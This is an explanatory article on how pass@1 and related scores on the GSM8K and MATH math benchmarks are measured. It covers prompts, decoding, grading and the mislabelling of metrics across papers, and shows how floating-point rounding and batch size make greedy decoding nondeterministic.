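# Comparing pass@1 scores on GSM8K and MATH across papers

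## The two benchmarks and the steps that produce a score

GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics questions that researchers use to measure how well language models reason through problems. GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, consists of word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. MATH consists of problems from high-school competitions. Papers usually report a model's result on each set as a percentage, often labeled pass@1, which is the chance that a single answer from the model is correct, averaged over the questions. Readers compare these percentages across papers to decide which model or training method is better. The comparison is difficult because each percentage also depends on choices about prompts, software and grading, and two papers can differ on all of these even when both report pass@1.

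### Questions and reference answers

GSM8K comes from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how contractors wrote its problems. There are about 8,500, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, *Grade School Math 8K*, lists 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, and GSM8K scores come from the test questions.

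Other workers re-solved every problem, and the team fixed or dropped those where the answers differed. When contractors checked a smaller batch again, they still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which Cobbe and colleagues use as their estimate of how many contain serious errors or ambiguities. If the GSM8K test set has the same rate, about 22 of its questions are faulty.

One of the shortest test questions concerns a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. The solver has to give the total number of bolts. The reference answer is a brief worked solution in English that ends like this:

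```
... 2+1=<<2+1=3>>3 bolts of fabric
#### 3
```

The double angle brackets mark arithmetic for a calculator. The final answer follows the four hash marks, and in GSM8K it is always a plain number.

MATH is a few months older than GSM8K. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 12,500 problems from contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, including 5,000 set aside for testing. Each problem is labelled with one of seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The problems are hard for people too. On a sample of 20, a student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

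Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* gives a Level 1 example. A spinner has three regions, A, B and C; it lands on A with probability 1/3 and on B with probability 5/12, and the solver has to find the probability of C as a common fraction. The reference solution ends in `\boxed{\frac{1}{4}}`. This is LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, in which `\frac{1}{4}` prints as a fraction and `\boxed` draws a frame around the final answer. (The card now carries a copyright takedown notice, and the site has disabled access to that copy of the data.)

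Some MATH answers are not single numbers. For a test question in another copy on Hugging Face, which involves converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the reference answer is `\left( 3, \frac{\pi}{2} \right)`. A model can write the same point correctly in several ways, so a program that compares answers character by character would reject some correct answers. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues put all reference answers into a consistent format and wrote comparison rules that ignore spaces and units, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order.

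### What a language model does with a question

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Decoding is the procedure that chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature 0 is the same as greedy decoding. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write.

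Models also differ in how far their training has gone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the main methods in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised collection. Fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces several answers to a question, a rule checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers rely heavily on this method for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

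The type of model limits how it can be tested. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may well follow a bare question with another question. Testers therefore tend to use a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the question. An instruction-tuned or reasoning model can take a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples.

### How the original papers scored models

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the GSM8K training questions and reported two kinds of score. For the first, the model wrote one solution per test question at temperature 0, and the researchers checked the final answer. For the second, the model wrote 100 solutions per question at temperature 0.7, a separately trained verifier model rated them all, and only the top-rated solution counted. Solutions could be up to 400 tokens long. Whenever the model wrote an expression in the double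 angle brackets, a calculator supplied the result. The first version of the calculator had bugs that, by the paper's estimate, lowered most of the published scores by less than 1%.

On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues had models give the final answer without any working. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and decoded with beam search, which keeps several candidate answers in play and returns the most probable. They did not fine-tune the largest version of GPT-3 because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning at that size. Instead, its prompt included eight example problems with final answers but no worked solutions, and it could use up to 20 tokens for its answer at temperature 0. Accuracy across all the models ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. A GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored highest, while the GPT-3 with about 175 billion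 scored 5.2%. Because the models were prepared and tested differently, the ranking in this first table of MATH scores cannot show how much of the difference came from the models themselves.

Written reasoning also had opposite effects in the two papers. When the best GPT-2 wrote out a full solution before its answer, its MATH accuracy fell to 5.3%. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that one early mistake derailed the rest of a solution, and they expected written solutions to help once models became more reliable. Most prompts now ask for written steps.

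### One question from the set to the average

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book about the software that runs such models, Verma (2026) argues that a score measures the whole pipeline, not just the model. The robe question can illustrate the pipeline's steps.

First, the evaluator decides which questions to run. Verma ran all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) used a random 1,000 questions from the dataset, so it may not have included the robe question.

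Next, the question goes into a prompt. A copy of the test set on Hugging Face puts a general instruction before the robe question: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." For an instruction-tuned model, software then usually wraps both parts in a chat template, the special tokens and role labels that the model expects around a message. Each part of the prompt besides the question is optional. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* left out the chat template. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a model with about a billion parameters, put eight worked examples before each GSM8K question. For the hardest MATH problems, *MATH Level 5*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, prescribes a last line that begins with "ANSWER:" and tells the model that it need not use a box.

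An inference engine, the program that runs the trained model, then generates an answer to the prompt token by token. The evaluator chooses the engine, the decoding method and the maximum number of tokens the model may write. Verma used the vLLM engine with greedy decoding. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, sampled at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They also set "top-p" to 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%.

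A program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and the score can depend on the rule it uses. Suppose the model writes that half of 2 bolts is 1 bolt, adds 2 and 1, gives `\boxed{3}`, and then remarks that this is enough for 1 robe. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that reads the contents of the box, which would return 3. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* used the last number in the text, which would return 1 and mark a correct solution wrong. Some evaluators apply more than one rule, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) did with a strict and a flexible rule on GSM8K.

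The grader, another program, compares the extracted answer with the reference. For the robe problem, it only has to match 3 with 3. MATH answers can be graded in more ways, and Epoch AI has used three: a text comparison with simple clean-up, a symbolic algebra program that treats 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and a second language model as judge.

None of these graders checks the reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks because a model can get full credit for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. The MATH paper contains an early example. The task was to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive numbers a > b with ab = 8. GPT-2 produced a string of false inequalities followed by the correct boxed answer, 8.

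Last comes the average. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) writes it out for GSM8K:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{100}{1319}\sum_{j=1}^{1319} b_j$$

Here b_j is 1 if the grader accepted the answer to question j and 0 otherwise. The robe question is therefore worth about 0.08 of a percentage point, and each question in the full MATH test set is worth 0.02. An evaluator who collects several answers per question must also choose how to combine them before taking this average.

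Most researchers use an evaluation harness, which is software that assembles the prompts, collects the answers and scores them. Its default settings determine many of the choices. A score's protocol is the complete set of choices behind it, including those defaults.

### Use in 2026

The strongest models have little room left to improve on either benchmark. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that models passed 90% on GSM8K within about three years of its release, and that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reached "almost perfect accuracy" on MATH in December 2024. The testing company Vals AI runs models on its own sample of 500 MATH questions. Its *MATH 500* (2026) ranking, dated January 9, 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, xAI's Grok 4 second with 96.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 third with 96.0%, a difference of two questions between first and third.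 Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer tests new models on it.

o1 scores 90.4% in the same ranking, which most people would not call almost perfect. Vals AI chose its own questions and wrote its own prompt. Without a matching record of the earlier run, nobody can tell whether the questions, the prompt or the grader accounts for the difference in scores.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models, counts a benchmark as saturated once frontier models score above 90%. Scores near the ceiling differ so little that they give almost no information about which model is better. Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced GSM8K, extrapolated from their own results that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced MATH, estimated in the same way that reaching 40% would take around 10³⁵ parameters. Neither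 group expected larger models alone to reach saturation, and both concluded that the field needed better methods, which it has since found. Verma measured 93.18% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters.

Smaller and unfinished models still have room to improve on GSM8K and MATH, and papers about them still report both. The base model in *Limite 1B* scored 80.52% on GSM8K and 60.70% on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven base models, most with around 30 billion parameters, and the best scored 92.80% on GSM8K. Papers on new kinds of model use the benchmarks too. *ReMaRL* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens across a passage instead of writing from left to right as ordinary models do. Its highest GSM8K score is 82.49%, but this is a generous figure because the table lists the best test score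 observed within each computing budget.

GSM8K and MATH are also used in reinforcement learning, because a question with one short, checkable answer can supply the reward during training as well as the grade afterwards. Hayes and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a model's parameters and moves toward the changes that score well. They trained some models on GSM8K and tested them on its test set, and trained others on the harder levels of MATH and tested them on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks.

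Researchers also use GSM8K to test inference software. Verma keeps the model, Qwen3-8B, and the questions fixed, changes one setting or piece of software at a time, and checks whether the score changes. He is testing the effect of each change rather than whether the model can do school arithmetic.

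## What pass@1 counts: one greedy answer, an average over samples, or a vote

Evaluators compute pass@1 in two ways. Some have the model answer each question once with greedy decoding and report the percentage it gets right. Others sample several answers to each question and report the average accuracy. The two results can differ by more than ten percentage points for the same model and questions, and papers call both pass@1. The related scores pass@k and maj@k also use several samples per question, but they combine the samples differently and are usually higher.

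### The pass@k formula

The "pass" in pass@1 comes from programming, where a program passes or fails a set of automatic tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python functions, on 164 problems. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the k programs the model writes for it passes all the problem's tests.

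The obvious way to measure this is to generate exactly k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes. The result can vary a lot from run to run, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and calculated what would happen, on average, if someone picked k of them at random. If n is the number of samples for a problem and c is the number of correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

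$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick all k from the n − c wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that every pick is wrong, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is right. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all problems.

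At k = 1, there are n ways to pick a sample and n − c ways to pick a wrong one, so

$$\text{pass@}1 = 1 - \frac{n-c}{n} = \frac{c}{n}$$

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, describes pass@1 for mathematics as the average success rate under sampling. It estimates this rate from eight answers per question at temperature 0.6, so a question with six correct answers scores 75%.

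The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the correct pass@k if p is the true chance of a correct answer, but its result is too low on average if p is estimated as c/n from a small sample. If the true chance is 0.5, for example, the true pass@2 is 0.75. An evaluator who draws two samples will get zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Using c/n for p gives pass@2 estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which average 0.625. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The two methods agree at k = 1.

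Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. With k above 1, no one could get that score by submitting one answer. For a further-trained version of Codex, a single program passed on 37.7% of the problems, and at least one of 100 programs passed on 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program with the highest average log-probability per token, 44.5% passed.

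### Three questions, worked through

Suppose a test has three questions, and at a fixed temperature a model's sampled answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct on the first, 0.6 on the second and 0.4 on the third. The true pass@1 is the average of the three, 63.3%. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling n answers per question and averaging the results. Some papers call this estimate avg@n or mean@n. A larger n makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its expected value.

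For pass@4, the chance that all four answers to a question are wrong is the chance of one wrong answer raised to the fourth power:

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{0.1^4 + 0.4^4 + 0.6^4}{3} \approx 94.8\%$$

Most of the increase comes from the third question, which rises from 40% to 87%.

For maj@k, the evaluator submits the most common final answer among k samples. With many samples, this answer is almost certainly right on the first two questions, because the correct answer gets more than half of the votes. On the third, the result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the other 60% of samples are split evenly among six wrong answers, the correct answer wins with 40% of the votes and maj@k approaches 100%. If they all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins and maj@k approaches 67%. Pass@1 and pass@k are the same in both cases, because the chance of a correct sample is still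 0.4.

| Measure | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, averaged over samples | 90% | 60% | 40% | 63.3% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| maj@k, many samples, wrong answers scattered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| maj@k, many samples, wrong answers agree | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| All four samples correct | 65.6% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
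| One greedy answer | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% | 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100% |

Real models make both kinds of error. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 300 MATH problems (m300) from five small open models. After Fan removed responses without an answer, the most common wrong answer made up more than half of the wrong responses on 36% to 68% of the problems with any wrong responses, depending on the model. A wrong answer wins a vote only if it appears more often than the correct one, which was less common, occurring on 4% to 22% of the problems with both correct and wrong samples.

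### Why greedy accuracy is a separate quantity

The last row of the table lists possibilities because the three chances do not determine the greedy result. For example, the model gets the second question right in 60% of samples at temperature 1. Its solutions might open with one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the first token always leads to a wrong answer and the other two always lead to the right one, sampling succeeds 60% of the time, but greedy decoding fails because it picks the first token, which is the most probable.

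If the third question's opening with probability 0.4 leads to the right answer and the two with probability 0.3 lead to wrong ones, greedy decoding succeeds even though most samples fail. Greedy decoding can also fail on the first question, if the most probable opening has a probability of only 0.1 and leads to a wrong answer, while the remaining 0.9 is divided among many less probable openings that lead to the right one. The greedy score on this test could be anything from zero to three out of three without any change to the sampled averages, because it depends on only one solution per question. The sampled averages cover all the solutions the model might write, in proportion to their probability.

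Greedy accuracy is also a poor estimate of accuracy with a vote, because many different solutions can end in the same answer and a vote adds them up. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, Fan measured 51.5% on MATH-500 as the average at temperature 0.6 and 68.0% with a vote among 16 samples. Going by Fan's figures, the model's greedy accuracy is between 54.3% and 56.5%, a little above the average but far below the vote.

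### How greedy decoding became the usual choice, and where it fails

The original GSM8K and MATH papers used greedy decoding, which has practical advantages. Generating one answer per question needs the least computation, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a temperature or random seed, although repeated greedy runs can still differ slightly. Low temperatures also suited single answers from the models of the time. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied samples make it more likely that one of them passes.

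Some developers of reasoning models still take one answer per question at temperature 0. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 open models, and the developers of two of the projects, LIMO and Oat-Zero, used this method.

But these models write much more than the ones in the early papers. Most of the models on that list had a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 400 in the first GSM8K tests. A longer text has more chances to loop, and greedy decoding makes loops hard to leave, because once repeating the previous passage is the most probable continuation, there is no random draw to break the pattern. The model then reaches the length limit without giving a final answer, and the question counts as wrong.

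Fan compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.6 on the m300 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1, scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and averaged 73.3% with sampling. Of its greedy failures, 92% had hit the length limit. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% with sampling, and 63% of its greedy responses fell into repetition loops. It is a base model for mathematics, so the problem also affects models that were not trained to reason at length.

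Repetition loops can also make a training method look better than it is. Fan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and its greedy accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps. Fan attributes the gain to the removal of these loops. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same base model on MATH-500 without further training, using decoding settings tuned for it, and measured 51.7%. Against that baseline, the gain from training would be about 12 points instead of 54. The prompts and software may also have differed, so decoding may not explain the whole gap between the two baselines.

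### What temperature does to accuracy

Temperature works on the raw scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens. If s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A lower temperature widens the gaps between token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have about 66% and 34% at 0.6, and about 88% and 12% at 0.2. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%, and sampling approaches greedy decoding. The shift is modest for a single token, but it applies to each of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a solution.

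Whether a lower temperature helps depends on the model. For the R1 distillation, Fan reports m300 scores of 61.7% with greedy decoding, 73.3% at temperature 0.6 and 71.4% at temperature 1, so accuracy is highest at an intermediate temperature. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gets worse as temperature rises, scoring around 55% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, 51.5% at 0.6 and 38.8% at 1. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't always understate a model's accuracy, and comparing these two models at temperature 0 would favour Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

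Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a more systematic test on nine reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used MATH-500 and two smaller sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 with 30 questions and AMC 2023 with 40. They first raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 while keeping top-p, the cutoff that excludes the least likely tokens, at 0.9. They also varied top-p in the same steps at a temperature of 0.8. They averaged each score over several random seeds before comparing settings, to reduce the effect of chance in any single run.

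Changing the temperature changed accuracy by up to 15%, and changing top-p changed it by up to 8%. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but made results less stable from run to run. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without reducing stability. These maximum effects are for all three benchmarks together, and according to the paper, variation is especially large on small benchmarks, so 15% is probably not typical of MATH-500.

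Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then using them for every benchmark. This prevents a setting shared by all models from favouring the ones it suits. But if someone tries eleven temperatures on the test questions and reports the best result, part of that result is luck, so the tuning needs a separate set of questions.

### What a vote adds

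Researchers also call majority voting self-consistency. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, write the rule as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \frac{\text{number of samples with answer } a}{\text{number of samples with a readable answer}}$$

Here â is the answer that the evaluator submits. They prefer the term "plurality voting" because the winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half. The correct answer is certain to win if more than half of the samples are correct, and it can win with fewer when the wrong answers differ from one another, as in the scattered version of the third question above. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to break ties and what to submit if no sample has a readable answer. Answers also need a common format before the count, or 1/2 and 0.5 will split the vote.

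Voting can change both the size of a score and the order of the models. Fan's results on m300, all from 16 samples per problem, are as follows:

| Model | pass@1, temperature 1 | pass@1, temperature 0.6 | maj@16 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30.3% | 43.6% | 60.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3% | 59.0% | 70.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 39.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% |
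| Qwen3-4B, without long reasoning | 77.3% | 78.1% | 86.9% | 92.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 89.3% | 92.7% |

Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is last in both pass@1 columns. It is almost 20 points behind Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at temperature 0.6, but one point ahead of it in the maj@16 column. The top two models also change places. Llama's single-answer scores are low partly because, at temperature 1, it ended 38% of its responses without a boxed answer, which accounts for about half of its failures. Each of these responses lowers pass@1, but a vote can still succeed if enough of the others agree on the correct answer.

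Fan uses these columns to sort a model's errors by what would remove them. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama is wrong 75.9% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 removes 15.1 points, and a vote removes another 32.0. Removing a further 10.8 points would require someone who knew the reference answers to pick out the correct samples. The last 18.0 points come from problems on which all 16 samples are wrong.

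Stronger models on harder questions may gain much less from a vote. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses to each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a larger reasoning model. A single response was correct 75.56% of the time, and the vote was correct 78.33% of the time. At least one of the 80 responses was correct on 91.67% of the problems, so on about 13% of them the model had found the correct answer but the vote did not select it. Choosing the response with the highest average log-probability, the rule that had helped Codex, lowered accuracy to 65.83%, worse than picking a response at random.

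The choice of measure matters just as much for claims about training, because accurate results from the same experiment can give readers very different ideas of how well a method works. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 150 steps of GRPO and tested it on MATH-500 before and after. Pass@1 rose by 12.6 points at temperature 1 and by 4.2 points at temperature 0.6. Maj@16 fell by 1.2 points, and pass@16 stayed at 83.6%. On GSM8K, pass@4 fell from 89.4% to 86.8%. The training mostly made the model give its most common answer more often, which helps a single random sample but does little for a vote, which that answer would have won anyway.

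### One label for several measures

A score's label doesn't reliably show how it was measured. The published AIME 2024 scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled are all listed as Pass@1, but the developers used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 answers per question. An average over 64 answers estimates the same quantity as one answer sampled at the same temperature, only more precisely, while a greedy answer measures a different quantity.

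The same score can have different labels within one paper. Zhang and colleagues, who compared ways to initialize a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, report GSM8K as pass@1 with greedy decoding. In the appendix, they describe the MATH-500 scores as pass@4 and the AIME scores as pass@32, both at temperature 0.6. In the main text, they call the same columns mean@4 and mean@32, which would make them averages.

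The AIME numbers are consistent with the appendix. One result for AIME 2024 is 73.33% with a standard deviation of zero, which means exactly 22 of the 30 questions in every run. An average over 32 answers per question would almost never equal the same whole number of questions in every run. The score is also far too high for an average, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the model that Zhang and colleagues started from, and no more than 37.0% for any model trained from it with reinforcement learning.

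This affects the paper's main comparison, because its summary column averages scores from five benchmarks that count one greedy answer on GSM8K, the best of four on MATH-500 and the best of 32 on each of three years of AIME. The paper's leading method averages 65.03%, against 62.40% for the standard one. On GSM8K, the only benchmark scored on single answers, the two are nearly equal, with 75.59% for the leading method and 75.64% for the standard one.

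The label Cons@k, short for consensus, also causes confusion, because many papers use it for a majority vote. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping long reasoning early, reports an Avg@5 of 87.8%, a Pass@5 of 97.0% and a Cons@5 of 72.6% for an 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation on MATH-500. This Cons@5 score cannot come from an ordinary majority vote, which can fail only when at most two of the five answers are correct. If the vote failed on 27.4% of the questions, and 3.0% had no correct answer, the average could be no higher than about 82%, which is below the reported 87.8%.

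The three numbers fit together if Cons@5 is the share of questions on which all five answers are correct. Hariri and colleagues write that measure as pass^k. It is easy to mistake for pass@k, but it falls as k grows, while pass@k rises. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter and colleagues say they generated the five answers with five random seeds and "deterministic decoding". They more likely sampled with fixed seeds, to make the runs repeatable, than used greedy decoding, because the model's answers varied quite a lot between seeds. It got 97.0% of the questions right at least once but only 72.6% right every time.

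## Why greedy decoding can give different answers from the same model

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same model and prompt often still give different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware, the inference engine and the number of questions the engine handles at once. Some engines also have default settings that alter the prompt or the choice of tokens. Rounding has changed scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 by up to about three percentage points, and a single default setting has changed one score by more than eleven.

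### From a rounding error to a different solution

Engines store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits. Three formats matter here:

| Format | Bits per number | Bits for the fraction | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 1.00098 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 1.00000012 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent. It can therefore store much larger and smaller numbers than FP16, with wider gaps between them.

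*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why the order of a sum matters, using the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

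A language model computes the score of each candidate token as a sum of thousands of products, and the inputs to that sum come from similar sums in earlier layers. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which slightly changes many scores. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so these changes can affect its choice only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

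Yuan and colleagues show a near-tie between two words in two BF16 runs of one model on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding can remove a lead of six percentage points because it corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the raw scores, the smallest difference BF16 can represent for scores between 16 and 32. Once the runs have chosen different words, each continues from its own text, so they may set up the problem differently or make different mistakes.

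A near-tie is rare at any one token, but a long solution is more likely to contain one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same passages alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token solution would have about a 43% chance of at least one change, and a 5,000-token chain of thought would almost certainly contain one.

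### Why the order of the sums changes

An older explanation is concurrent execution. A GPU runs thousands of small calculations, called threads, at the same time, and they don't always finish in the same order. If the GPU adds their results as they arrive, the order of addition can change from run to run.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the order in which threads finish is not the main cause. That order matters only if threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, and running a language model usually involves no such step. The company instead attributes the differences to changes in the size of the batch, the group of prompts that an engine processes together. On a public server, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations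 on the GPU, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on other people's requests, and the same can happen on other kinds of processor.

The company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. After it switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

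Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment supports this account. They ran each passage alone twice before batching it, and the top token never differed between the two solo runs. The effect of batching was erratic. In BF16, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 55% of positions in 256-token passages, but at none in 512-token passages. In 320-token passages, batches of 8 and 16 had an effect but a batch of 32 did not. Someone who tested only 512-token passages would wrongly conclude that batch size makes no difference.

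Verma saw similar behaviour with a single prompt. In a first series of tests on Qwen3-8B, a batch size of 8 changed the answer from the 58th token onward, but batch sizes of 32 and 128 did not change it. In five repeats of the series, the answer was the same at every batch size.

This problem can occur in a benchmark run even without outside traffic, because an engine typically works on many questions together and the batch changes as short solutions finish and long ones continue. The GPU model and the choice of kernels also matter, as does the number of GPUs, because several GPUs split the sums between them.

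### How far hardware and number format move a score

Yuan and colleagues measured these effects on MATH-500. They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding on two types of Nvidia GPU (the A100 and the L40S), with two or four GPUs and with batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. That makes 12 setups, and they tested each in all three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores, a measure of how far a typical score lies from the average, in percentage points:

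| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On A100s in BF16, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored anywhere from 85.4% to 88.6%, a difference of 16 questions, when only the batch size and the number of GPUs changed. Two papers could use setups from opposite ends of that range and report scores 3.2 points apart for the same model. In FP32 the range was 86.6% to 87.0%, or two questions. Those scores fall in the middle of the BF16 range, so FP32 made the score more repeatable without raising it.

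The paper's abstract reports that accuracy varied by up to 9%. This figure comes from AIME 2024, where each question is worth more than three percentage points.

A reader can't correct a published score for the hardware used to produce it. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied somewhat more with small batches, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They found no clear pattern in the accuracies, because a changed token may or may not change the final answer.

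Averaging over several sampled answers makes the score steadier. Across the six A100 setups in BF16, the standard deviation of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score was 1.14 points with one greedy answer per question and 0.32 points with the average of four sampled answers.

Two evaluators with identical hardware can still run a model in different number formats. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared greedy decoding in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Their main tests covered six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated runs in one format gave identical outputs, but between 49% and 100% of outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and benchmark. Getting the same text from repeated runs on one machine therefore doesn't show that other evaluators will get it too.

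### What it costs to make runs agree

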